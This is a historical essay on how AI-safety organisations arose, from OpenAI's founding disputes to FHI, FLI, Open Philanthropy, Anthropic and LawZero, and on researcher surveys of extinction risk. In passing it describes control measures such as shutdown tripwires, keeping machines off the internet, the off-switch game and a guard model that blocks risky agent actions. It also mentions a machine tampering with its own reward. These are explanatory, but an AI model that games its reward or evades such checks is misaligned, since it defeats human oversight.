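Musk says he tried the government first. He met President Obama in May 2015. He told Isaacson that "Obama got it" but was not going to do anything about it. Axios reported in *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* that, during the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company's lawyer William Savitt asked him whether anyone else had ever claimed that the meeting was about AI safety. The question doesn't show that Musk's account is false, but Isaacson's version relies on Musk's word.

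Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, proposed the laboratory later the same month. His email of 25 May is the earliest in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages released through the lawsuit and by OpenAI. Altman thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was going to be developed anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would receive start-up pay. Musk replied two hours later that the idea was "probably worth a conversation".

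Yudkowsky had given up a similar argument in 2002. This kind of argument assumes that the new group will be more careful than the people it is trying to beat, and that entering the race won't make everybody hurry. Altman didn't defend either assumption in his email, and Musk didn't ask him to.

On 24 June Altman sent a fuller plan. The laboratory would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", a distributed version of the future that he said seemed the safest. He added that safety should be "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology. When it wasn't obvious how to use it for the good of the world, five people would decide: Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

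Both reasons were there at the beginning, but Altman stated them and Musk only agreed. The plan had a weakness as a way of distributing power, since five men would have made the hardest decisions about the most powerful technology in the world.

In November Altman proposed a real safeguard, bylaws under which researchers would need the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk's reply dealt only with the corporate structure. He wanted the laboratory to be independent of Y Combinator, and suggested that an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would "probably" be better.

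On 8 December, Musk drafted an opening for the public announcement of OpenAI. He wrote that OpenAI would spread AI technology as widely as possible, as an extension of individual human wills, so that the power of digital intelligence was "not overly concentrated". This short description of OpenAI's purpose focused on distributing power and didn't mention extinction or accidents. That may not tell us much about his private priorities, because he told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent, and a warning of doom might have put some candidates off.

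Musk also wanted the announcement to promise $1 billion, because $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He said he would cover whatever others didn't provide. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he eventually gave at least $38 million.

### The quarrel with Page

Musk testified in April 2026 that OpenAI existed because Page had called him a "speciesist," according to Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026). Musk said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. Page answered that this would be fine as long as AI survived, and used the word to criticize him for caring more about humans. Musk said he had asked himself what the opposite of Google would be and arrived at an open-source nonprofit.

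Musk gave this account while suing OpenAI for abandoning its original purpose, so he had an interest in making that purpose sound as noble as possible. He was also recalling a conversation at least a decade old. Something like it probably happened. Metz and colleagues interviewed two guests from the party where they place the quarrel, and report that Page imagined many kinds of intelligence competing for resources, with the best one winning. In Isaacson's version, Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed us, since a conscious machine might be just as valuable as a person. Those views are close to the one Musk described, but neither account has Page saying that human extinction would be fine.

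The date of the quarrel matters more than the wording. Isaacson puts it at Musk's birthday party in 2013, but Metz and colleagues put it at his 44th, in July 2015. If it happened in July 2015, Altman had already proposed the laboratory and Musk had agreed to his plan, so the insult could still have made Musk more determined but can't have given anyone the idea for OpenAI. If it happened in 2013, it may help to explain why Musk tried to stop Page from buying DeepMind a few months later.

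The accounts also differ on how the friendship ended. Metz and colleagues write that the two men stopped speaking soon after the party. Musk testified that Page cut him off for recruiting the Google researcher Ilya Sutskever, who committed to OpenAI in December 2015. Fortune (2023) notes that it included the pair in its 2016 list of business leaders who were surprisingly close friends.

Musk also told the jury that he "came up with the idea" for OpenAI. The emails don't support this, because Altman suggested the idea to him and asked for his thoughts, though they may have discussed it before. Musk's claim to have recruited key people is easier to believe. On the day OpenAI launched, he offered to call any recruit who seemed uncertain and said he had made this his "absolute top priority".

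### DeepMind as the opponent

In February 2016 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, asked Musk how much OpenAI should pay its researchers. Rival companies were offering far more, and Musk told him to go higher. "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress," he wrote. He thought it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

The phrase could mean either a superintelligence that rules the world by itself or a person who rules the world through one. Musk's co-founders later took him to mean the second, writing to him in 2017 that he was afraid Hassabis might create "an AGI dictatorship". Hassabis did think a single project offered the best chance of safe AI. But he had also warned Musk about AI in the first place, and DeepMind's founders had made Google promise them an independent ethics board and no military use. Musk had some reason to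 distrust a board that Google could ignore, but he gave no evidence in these emails that Hassabis wanted to rule the world.

A few days earlier, Musk had guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating what he called "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, so he wanted OpenAI to have "a high sense of urgency" and to achieve something significant within six to nine months. Sutskever replied that the field still lacked key ideas, and that solving the one problem Musk had picked out would not be enough. In the parts of these exchanges that the court and OpenAI have released, nobody discusses how to make the resulting machine safe.

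Musk gave a calmer statement of his reasons that April, after a journalist asked about Mark Zuckerberg's remark that Musk's fears were "hysterical". In a private email, Musk told an assistant that it was wise to approach AI with caution and make sure that its power was "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person". He wrote that this was why they had created OpenAI. He was answering a request for comment and presumably expected his words to be published, but they match the December draft and the angrier email about DeepMind, which he wrote only to colleagues.

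### Should OpenAI share its research?

Altman and Musk had concluded that many competing AI systems would be safer than a few controlled by big corporations, according to Isaacson, and Musk wanted OpenAI to publish its software so that lots of people could build on it. On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court documents emailed to object. The writer had noticed Musk and his colleagues praising open-source AI in interviews, and warned that openness was no panacea and might increase the risk to the world. The email linked to "Should AI Be Open?", a post on the blog Slate Star Codex.

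Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders, and Sutskever summarised the argument for them. If AI improves very suddenly once it reaches a certain level, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then publishing everything would let an unscrupulous person with enough computers skip the work of making it safe and set off the sudden improvement with an unsafe AI. Sutskever didn't dispute this, and answered that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment.

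Musk replied five minutes later: "Yup".

That one word is awkward for his testimony that he set out to create an open-source nonprofit. There are other signs that he agreed. In March 2016 Brockman sent him a draft answer for *Wired*, which said that in the longer term it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. Musk said it sounded good. In April 2018 he raised no objection to a draft charter that predicted OpenAI would publish less for reasons of safety and security. Musk therefore knew all along that secrecy was possible, and Brockman meant to tell the public about it too. A less flattering detail in the emails is that Sutskever defended openness in the short term as a way to attract staff.

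Sutskever's compromise also has a problem that nobody raised in the exchange. He proposed that OpenAI become less open as AI came near, but the objection was about a sudden rise, which might give little warning that AI was near. By then OpenAI would have published most of what an unscrupulous builder needed. A gradual rise would leave time to become less open, but openness would also be less dangerous in that case.

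Brockman made a better case for wide distribution in his answers for *Wired*. If many agents have about the same capabilities, he argued, they could keep any one bad actor in check. The ten-project example depends on this belief. It is plausible for ordinary crimes, where defenders outnumber attackers, but much less so for an engineered disease, which one person can release faster than everyone else can make a vaccine. It also assumes that the agents do what their owners want. And if a laboratory stops sharing its science when the science becomes powerful, whoever runs the laboratory decides who benefits, so the fear of concentrated control applies to OpenAI as well.

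### The struggle of 2017

OpenAI's leaders had to face this question because computing turned out to be expensive. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that they needed to expand from 600 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, to 5,000 as soon as possible, and then increase spending exponentially every year. He thought they could ultimately build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. A charity was unlikely to raise that much. According to Brockman's notes of a meeting on 13 July, Musk said that a nonprofit had been right early on but might not be any longer, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed.

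On 11 August an OpenAI program beat the best human players at a one-against-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk called this "the triggering event" for the next step, and they began to negotiate over a company. He wanted between 50% and 60% of the shares, according to a message of Brockman's. On 13 September he told Sutskever that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". Investors, meaning mostly himself, would appoint four directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have three seats. Musk expected the board to grow as new investors and independent directors joined:

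| Directors on the board | Appointed through Musk's investment round | Share of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 57% |
| 12 | 4 | 33% |
| 16 | 4 | 25% |

Musk said that 25% was the least influence he would be comfortable with. On these figures he was offering to give up control, and he said that if everyone else on such a board was against him, he should probably lose. But he also proposed that nobody could join the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed. Any two directors could then have kept a newcomer out. This would have stopped Musk from packing the board with allies, but it would also have let two of his own directors block new members and so preserve his majority for as long as he liked.

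Sutskever and Brockman saw the danger, and on 20 September they emailed Musk and Altman about it under the subject line "Honest Thoughts", though they didn't mention the voting rule. They said Musk claimed not to want control of the final AGI but had shown during the negotiation that "absolute control is extremely important" to him. They feared that he would keep it as the company got closer to AGI, whatever he intended at the time. They wrote that they shared his worry that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship, so it was a bad idea to create a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to.

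This was Musk's own argument for founding OpenAI, applied to Musk instead of Hassabis. If no one person can safely own AGI, then Musk can't either, even if he has good intentions and is no worse than Hassabis.

Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* describes another part of the letter, in which the two men said they hadn't been able to fully trust Altman's judgement either. They didn't understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive, and asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. They also admitted that the prospect of making money had kept them from objecting sooner.

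Musk replied nine minutes later. He called the letter "the final straw" and told them to either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. He said he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment to stay, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" who was paying for them to create a start-up. Altman wrote the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

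### How Musk left

On 31 January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied with an argument for a major expansion and more effort on safety. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote. Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to run Tesla's AI work, told Musk that OpenAI could not raise money on the scale it needed and might even be making things worse, because Google could copy whatever it published. He thought the most promising option was to attach OpenAI to Tesla and fund it from the carmaker's revenue. Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman and said Karpathy was "exactly right". They didn't accept the proposal, and Musk left the board on 20 February.

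In a blog post, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, OpenAI (2024) said that Musk demanded majority ownership and absolute control, walked away when he didn't get them and then predicted that OpenAI would fail. The documents in the post support most of this. In September 2017, for instance, Musk had his wealth manager register a company called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies. But OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit and made him sound slightly worse than the documents do. Musk asked for "initial control", which his co-founders described as "absolute control". The post's timeline also says that in January 2018 Musk said OpenAI would certainly fail unless it merged into Tesla. But in his email of 31 January he named a major expansion of OpenAI as another possible path, and he did not rule that out until the following day.

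Musk says he was deceived. He testified that he could have started OpenAI as a for-profit company and "specifically chose not to", and that Altman and Brockman broke their promise to keep it a charity. Some evidence supports him. After the quarrel of 2017, his co-founders told him they wanted to continue as a nonprofit, but in March 2019 they created a company that could pay its first investors up to 100 times what they put in.

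However, Musk had himself suggested an ordinary company in 2015 and registered one in 2017, and nobody hid the new structure from him. His associate Shivon Zilis described the plan for capped returns to him in March and April 2018. Altman sent him the announcement before publishing it, and Musk's recorded response was to ask Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the new company. Musk had also told OpenAI in December 2018 that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it", and it's hard to see how a charity could have raised that much. He called the change "a bait and switch" in a message to Altman in October 2022, after hearing that investors valued OpenAI at $20 billion. Musk could fairly object to how far OpenAI went, from a modest company under a nonprofit's control to a commercial giant, but he told the jury that it should never have become a business at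 all.

Savitt suggested at the trial that Musk's concern for safety grew whenever somebody else was in charge. This fits what Musk wrote about control. He objected to Page, then to Hassabis and later to Altman, but in 2017 he asked his co-founders to trust him with the power he didn't trust others to hold. It doesn't fit his fear of extinction nearly as well, since he gave his warnings in 2014 and paid for other people's safety research before OpenAI existed. His fears about control and extinction were still mixed together after he left. In the email of December 2018, he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside DeepMind and Google at 0% and added, "Unfortunately, humanity's future is in the hands of Demis." OpenAI removed the name when it published the email, but it appears in the copy on Tech Emails, an online collection of trial documents.

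## Who else took up the case, and what did they found?

By the time Musk gave his $10 million in January 2015, other people had been founding institutes on the subject for ten years. Nick Bostrom had one at Oxford, and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had made his money from Skype, had helped start two more. These institutes could get a hearing from professors and large donors, which Yudkowsky's mostly couldn't.

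### Bostrom at Oxford

Bostrom was interested in superintelligence before Yudkowsky had an institute. In 1998 he published a paper on how soon it might arrive, and in 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford that studied several threats to humanity besides AI. It stayed small. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) puts its 2013 budget at about $1 million, a little less than MIRI's income the following year. The two institutes worked together. Yudkowsky wrote for the book on catastrophic risks that Bostrom co-edited in 2008, and Stuart Armstrong of FHI co-wrote MIRI's paper on corrigibility.

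In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom combined the separate claims about dangerous machines into one argument. He thought that AI would probably pass from human level to far beyond it within a few years at most, although he didn't rule out a slower rise. The first project to get there might then have such a lead that nobody could stop its machine from pursuing its goals. He used his two theses from 2012, orthogonality and instrumental convergence, to argue that this could end in human extinction. Much of the book is about possible remedies, which Bostrom divided into limits on what a machine can do, such as keeping it off the internet, and ways of shaping its goals. He expected the limits to help only for a while.

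GiveWell, a charity evaluator, found the argument plausible but listed several ways it could fail. A narrow system that only reads scientific papers and proposes experiments might change the world before anyone builds a general one. A machine with a bad goal might tamper with itself to maximize its own reward and leave us alone. Machines might also improve slowly, since chess programs took decades to go from playing at the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone.

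FHI closed in April 2024. Oxford's philosophy faculty had stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020, and later declined to renew the remaining contracts. By the time it closed, its former staff were working at AI companies, other institutes and grant-makers.

### Tallinn, Cambridge and Boston

Tallinn came to the subject through Yudkowsky's essays, which he read in 2009. He arranged to meet Yudkowsky and became one of the institute's donors. In 2011 he defended the institute to Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, in a conversation that GiveWell (2011) published. He wanted researchers to develop "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AGI down if it began to behave abnormally, though he admitted that nobody could yet say how useful they would be. Karnofsky said this was his problem with the work, some of which he compared to trying to design Facebook before anyone used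 the internet.

Tallinn had more success with academics. In 2011 he shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Huw Price, a philosopher about to move to Cambridge, and said he thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from cancer or heart disease. Price introduced him to Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, who had written a book about threats to civilisation. The three founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012.

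In March 2014 Tallinn and four others founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in Boston. The best known was Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The others were Viktoriya Krakovna, who later joined DeepMind's safety researchers, the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark and the physicist Anthony Aguirre. FLI began with volunteers and now has more than 35 full-time staff, mainly because Vitalik Buterin gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021.

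Tallinn also put money into companies trying to build AGI. He was an early investor in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first funding round. Like Legg, he seems to have thought it better to have some influence over the builders than none.

### Puerto Rico, January 2015

FLI held its first conference in Puerto Rico on the first weekend of 2015. Tegmark wanted to bring together people who feared superintelligence and AI researchers who were tired of hearing about it. The organisers circulated a four-paragraph open letter there and published it on 12 January. The signatories praised AI's potential and called for research to make it "robust and beneficial", but did not mention extinction.

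A longer document that accompanied the letter divided the work into four parts:

| Part | The question |
|---|---|
| Verification | Does the system meet its specification? |
| Validity | Does a system that meets its specification do anything we don't want? |
| Security | Can outsiders tamper with it? |
| Control | Can people still correct it once it is running? |

Wiener's bottle factory would pass verification, since it made bottles exactly as instructed, but fail on validity. Engineers already had methods for verification and security. The early advocates worried mainly about validity and control, and the document listed those problems alongside ones that researchers already respected.

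The signatories included Legg and his two co-founders; Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who had co-written the standard AI textbook; and three pioneers of neural networks, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Their signatures are hard to interpret, because Oren Etzioni also signed even though he thought one-sided stories about the dangers were giving the field a bad name.

GiveWell answered that if the signatories did support research on losing control of AI, that was a reason to take the danger more seriously. If they had signed without thinking about it, GiveWell argued, then people well placed to examine the danger weren't examining it, which was a reason to prepare. But evidence can't support the same conclusion whichever way it turns out. Careless signatures would suggest that the problem was neglected, so extra money might go further, but they wouldn't make the danger any more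 likely to be real.

### What the money bought

Musk announced his gift three days after the letter came out, and FLI invited proposals. About 300 teams applied, for nearly $100 million in total. On 1 July FLI chose 37 teams to share about $7 million from Musk and Open Philanthropy, according to Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*. Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* now gives the total as $6.5 million. FLI kept about $4 million of the programme's money for later work.

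The projects ranged from autonomous weapons to the economics of automation. Three teams aimed to have machines learn people's preferences by watching them, and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI had a project on aligning superintelligent systems. The Oxford Martin School reported that the largest award, $1.5 million, was for an AI policy centre that Oxford and Cambridge would run. FLI recommended Bostrom to lead it, so some of Musk's money went to Bostrom, whose book Musk had recommended five months before his gift.

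One of the smallest grants went to AI Impacts, a project that studies when human-level AI might arrive and what would follow. Grace (2015) reported in *New funding for AI Impacts* that the project had $49,310 from FLI and $8,700 from FHI, enough for one part-time researcher until September 2016. In 2016, Katja Grace and several colleagues surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task within 45 years. The survey became one of the most widely cited sources on what AI researchers expect.

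Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, was to receive $255,160. Kumar's *AI Researcher Percy Liang* (2016) describes the problem he studied, which was that existing methods mostly fit a system to its training data and offer little assurance when conditions change. In 2016 Liang and his student Jacob Steinhardt published a way to estimate how often a system is wrong in new conditions, even if nobody has marked its answers.

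As a simplified example of how that is possible, suppose three equally good sensors on a car each judge whether the road ahead is clear. If each is right 90% of the time and they make their mistakes independently, any two will agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Someone who sees them agree 82% of the time can infer, without looking at the road, that each is right about 90% of the time, as long as the sensors do better than guessing. Steinhardt and Liang's method is more general, but it also assumes independence. If fog misleads all three sensors at once, they will agree and all be wrong.

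Open Philanthropy reviewed the whole programme in its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). FLI had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. These counts are weak evidence of the programme's effect, because academics publish papers and attend workshops anyway. Daniel Dewey, who had helped to run the programme, thought that four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow, and that nine more were promising and probably wouldn't have happened otherwise, but he hadn't evaluated any of them in depth. Eight other grants went to people who would probably have done similar work regardless. Open Philanthropy had also become more worried that some applicants were relabelling research they already meant to do.

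The letter may have had a bigger effect through the U.S. National Science Foundation, which pays for research every year, than through Musk's single gift. An official at the agency contacted Russell partly because of the letter, and Russell then persuaded the agency to use similar language in one of its calls for proposals.

### Karnofsky's criticism of 2012

Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007 to find charities that could prove they did good at a reasonable cost. That same year, people around Yudkowsky told Karnofsky about AI risk. He wrote for GiveWell (2010) that it was a shame many people laughed the subject off, but that he did not think the Singularity Institute was a good place to give money. Donors kept asking him about it, and on 11 May 2012 he explained his reasons at length in a LessWrong post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*.

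Karnofsky's most original objection was that the institute assumed an AGI would be an agent. He pointed out that most software isn't. Google Maps, for example, scores the possible routes and shows you the best one, but it doesn't drive you there. A tool like this and an agent both begin by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given the available data. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool displays it, explains what would probably happen and waits for a person to decide. Karnofsky thought programmers could usually leave out the step that carries out the action. A machine without that step would have no goals to get right, and it could help people design a safe agent later.

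Karnofsky also thought that even a carefully designed Friendly AI would be extremely dangerous. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute switched on its machine, even after a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument for its safety. He reasoned that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct the mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares now make a similar argument about having only one attempt. In 2012, however, Yudkowsky hoped to succeed in that attempt, while Karnofsky thought that trying might make a catastrophe more likely.

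Like Hanson, Karnofsky doubted that AGI would arrive in a sudden jump. He also thought that any theory from 2012 might be useless by the time AGI came.

Karnofsky was just as critical of the organisation, which he said had few impressive supporters and few achievements to support its claims to superior rationality. He also cited the theft of $118,803 from it in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, read a draft of the critique and largely agreed. He said that the complaints were either correct, especially about the institute's past competence, or mistaken in ways that it had never clearly explained in print.

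Karnofsky's prediction about tools was half right. The first version of ChatGPT was much more like a tool than an agent, since it wrote text and a person decided what to do with it. But customers and companies found it useful for such a system to act on its own answers, and developers soon let their models run programs and use websites. Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents in a race for power. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore safety theory, so the remedy was to stop them from launching the machine. That answer doesn't cover careful companies that build agents for convenience.

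### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky explained his reversal four years later in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2012 he had assumed that any important subject must have experts. Since hardly any experts endorsed MIRI's arguments, he inferred that they had good objections they weren't bothering to state.

Karnofsky began to doubt this after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. As far as he could tell, their colleagues had no particular objections but were either uninterested or afraid of looking foolish. He stayed in touch with MIRI, and in January 2014 he told Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser that he was interested in global catastrophes generally, not only in those that might end humanity, according to Open Philanthropy's *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential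 risk* (2014).

Then *Superintelligence* came out. Karnofsky had skimmed it in advance and thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful, so he expected AI researchers to ignore it or criticise it harshly. Instead it got a lot of favourable attention, and Russell publicly agreed that there was a problem. The critics' arguments seemed weak to Karnofsky, and none of the AI researchers among them used his argument about tools. He was also learning about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, and this made him think that agents might be easier to build than tools. Reports from Puerto Rico finally convinced him that the hidden objections didn't exist, and that no academic field had taken responsibility for the question.

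Karnofsky changed his mind more because he now read the experts' silence differently than because he had found a new argument for the danger. That is a reasonable basis for changing his mind, but it depends on having looked for objections in the right places. He admitted that his opinion of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often worry about AI, had also improved. A critic could say that he was persuaded partly because he had come to like the people making the case. His account also suggests how Yudkowsky's arguments came to influence a major donor. Karnofsky had known them for seven years, but he took them much more seriously after an Oxford professor restated them and a leading computer scientist agreed.

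### The sums that followed

GiveWell's side project for riskier giving had by then become Open Philanthropy, which mainly distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It contributed $1,186,000 to FLI's grants in 2015. Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that AI risk would be a major priority and that he was making a larger "bet" on it than on Open Philanthropy's other causes.

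Russell was among the first to benefit. In 2016, Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million to establish his Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and other professors at Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan joined him. One of the center's main subjects was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a person's goal from their behavior. People often fail to get what they want, so a machine that assumes they always succeed will draw the wrong conclusion, such as that a beaten chess player had meant to lose. Russell's group also developed the off-switch game.

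Open Philanthropy initially doubted that safety theorists would achieve anything, and Karnofsky criticized MIRI in 2012. The fund still gave MIRI more than $14.7 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum. It gave about twice as much, $30 million, to OpenAI, which was building AI, and the grant put Karnofsky on OpenAI's board. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century* discusses whether he regrets it.

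The grant directory Granted AI lists a roughly $40 million call for technical safety research from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The budget is about six times what FLI awarded in 2015.

### Three organisations founded by people from the laboratories and universities

Dario Amodei was one of the technical advisers who helped Karnofsky understand AI. In 2013 he had joined a discussion with Karnofsky and MIRI about MIRI's strategy, and in 2015 he sat on the panel that chose FLI's grants. He argued for 11 proposals at the first stage, of which 10 advanced and 4 eventually received money. Open Philanthropy thought the 10 would have failed at that stage without his support.

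Amodei joined OpenAI the following year and rose to lead its research. At the end of 2020 he left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. He has said the founders all believed that models would keep getting better with more computing power, but that computing power alone wouldn't give them good values. Anthropic justifies competing by arguing that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety among the leaders. Altman had given Musk nearly the same reason for starting OpenAI. Anthropic is now one of the few companies that train the most capable models. Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei, works there.

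Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said the company's only goal and product would be a safe superintelligence, and that it would sell nothing until it had built one, so that commercial pressure couldn't push safety aside. This removes one reason to hurry, but not the fear that somebody else will finish first. Investors valued the company at $32 billion in April 2025, when it had no product. Gross left that summer, and Sutskever became chief executive. The company has said very little about how it plans to make a superintelligence safe, so outsiders can't judge its progress.

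Bengio signed the 2015 letter but didn't redirect his own research until 2023, when he decided that companies were approaching AGI too fast. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, with about $30 million from donors including Tallinn, FLI and Coefficient Giving. He wants to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true but has no goals and takes no actions. This is very close to the tool Karnofsky described in 2012.

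Scientist AI could also act as a guard for other companies' agents. The guard would estimate the chance that each proposed action will cause harm, and block the action if that chance is too high. The limit would have to be very low. If an agent takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, the chance of at least one such harm is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The guard must also foresee consequences about as well as the agent does, or the agent may settle on harmful actions that the guard rates as safe.

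LawZero had about 30 employees in February 2026 and planned to grow to more than 100. The Canadian government had signed a letter of intent to support it, and the two sides were reportedly discussing more than $100 million in funding. LawZero spends most of its money on computing power, the same expense that drove OpenAI to look for investors.

### How much of this goes back to Yudkowsky, Legg and Musk?

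In the table below, a link is direct if one of the three men provided much of an organisation's early funding, or if its founders came from a laboratory he helped create. A link is partial if it came through another person, writings or a smaller amount of funding.

| Organisation | Year | Founders | Documented link | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | 2005, closed 2024 | Nick Bostrom | Yudkowsky wrote for Bostrom's 2008 book; Musk's gift included money for a policy centre under Bostrom | Partial |
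| Open Philanthropy | 2011, as GiveWell Labs | Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, later with Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | People around Yudkowsky told Karnofsky about AI risk in 2007 | Partial |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | 2012 | Martin Rees, Huw Price, Jaan Tallinn | Tallinn came to the subject through Yudkowsky; Musk became an adviser | Partial |
| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and three others | Musk paid for most of its first grants | Direct |
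| One Hundred Year Study on AI, Stanford | 2014 | Eric Horvitz | None | None found |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 2016 | Stuart Russell | Russell's textbook discussed Yudkowsky's work; Musk's gift helped to fund research at Berkeley | Partial |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Dario and Daniela Amodei and colleagues | The founders came from OpenAI, which Musk co-founded | Direct |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross, Daniel Levy | Musk recruited Sutskever to OpenAI | Direct |
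| LawZero | 2025 | Yoshua Bengio | Early money came from Tallinn and FLI | Partial |

A direct link doesn't mean any of the three approved. Musk left OpenAI's board almost three years before Anthropic's founders left the company. Legg isn't in the table, because he influenced the field mainly from inside DeepMind.

Some of this work would very probably have happened without any of them. Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft, and Bart Selman of Cornell chaired a panel on AI's long-term future for the main American society of AI researchers in 2008 and 2009. Its members were sceptical about an intelligence explosion but agreed that researchers should study how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems. Horvitz's study at Stanford, meant to run for a century, includes loss of control among its subjects. These people had senior positions and didn't need Yudkowsky's help to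 be listened to, though they had certainly heard the talk about superintelligence.

Engineers would also have needed much of the research for ordinary reasons. A carmaker needs to know when its software will fail, whether or not it worries about extinction. In 2013 researchers at Google and elsewhere found that tiny changes to a picture could make a neural network misidentify it, and many people began working on the problem because it was a striking fault in a useful product. CHAI's favourite method, inverse reinforcement learning, is also older than the institutes. Russell proposed it in 1998 and developed it in 2000 with Andrew Ng, who later dismissed worries about evil AI.

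In 2015 MIRI and FHI did most of the dedicated work on the dangers of superintelligence, on about $1 million a year each. Karnofsky thought effective altruists deserved much of the credit for the attention the subject had received. Bostrom would probably have written about it even without Yudkowsky. But Tallinn and Karnofsky, who together funded or raised the money for much of the later work, both first heard the case from Yudkowsky or people around him. Without him, researchers would probably have taken up the problem several years later, perhaps only after language models had made it hard to ignore.

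## How many researchers share the concern, and what do the doubters say?

In 2011 Legg expected the dangers of AI to stay a fringe subject until researchers thought human-level machines would arrive in their lifetimes. Many now think so, and about half of those who answered the latest large survey put the chance of human extinction or something comparably bad at 10% or more. AI Impacts, which received one of the Future of Life Institute's first grants, has run this survey four times. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 but didn't publish them until September 2026, so they don't reflect what researchers have learned since.

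### What the surveys found

AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal, according to the Hungarian press report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026). AI Impacts received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

The main question was how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, and the mean was 18.3% because a minority gave very high figures. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania points out that a quarter of the answers were 1% or lower and a quarter were 25% or higher, and concludes that "the field can't agree on anything". The respondents do disagree about the size of the risk, but about three quarters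 of them put it at 1% or more, which would be alarming for any other technology.

| Round | Median chance of an outcome as bad as extinction | Even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 5% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 10% | 2042 |

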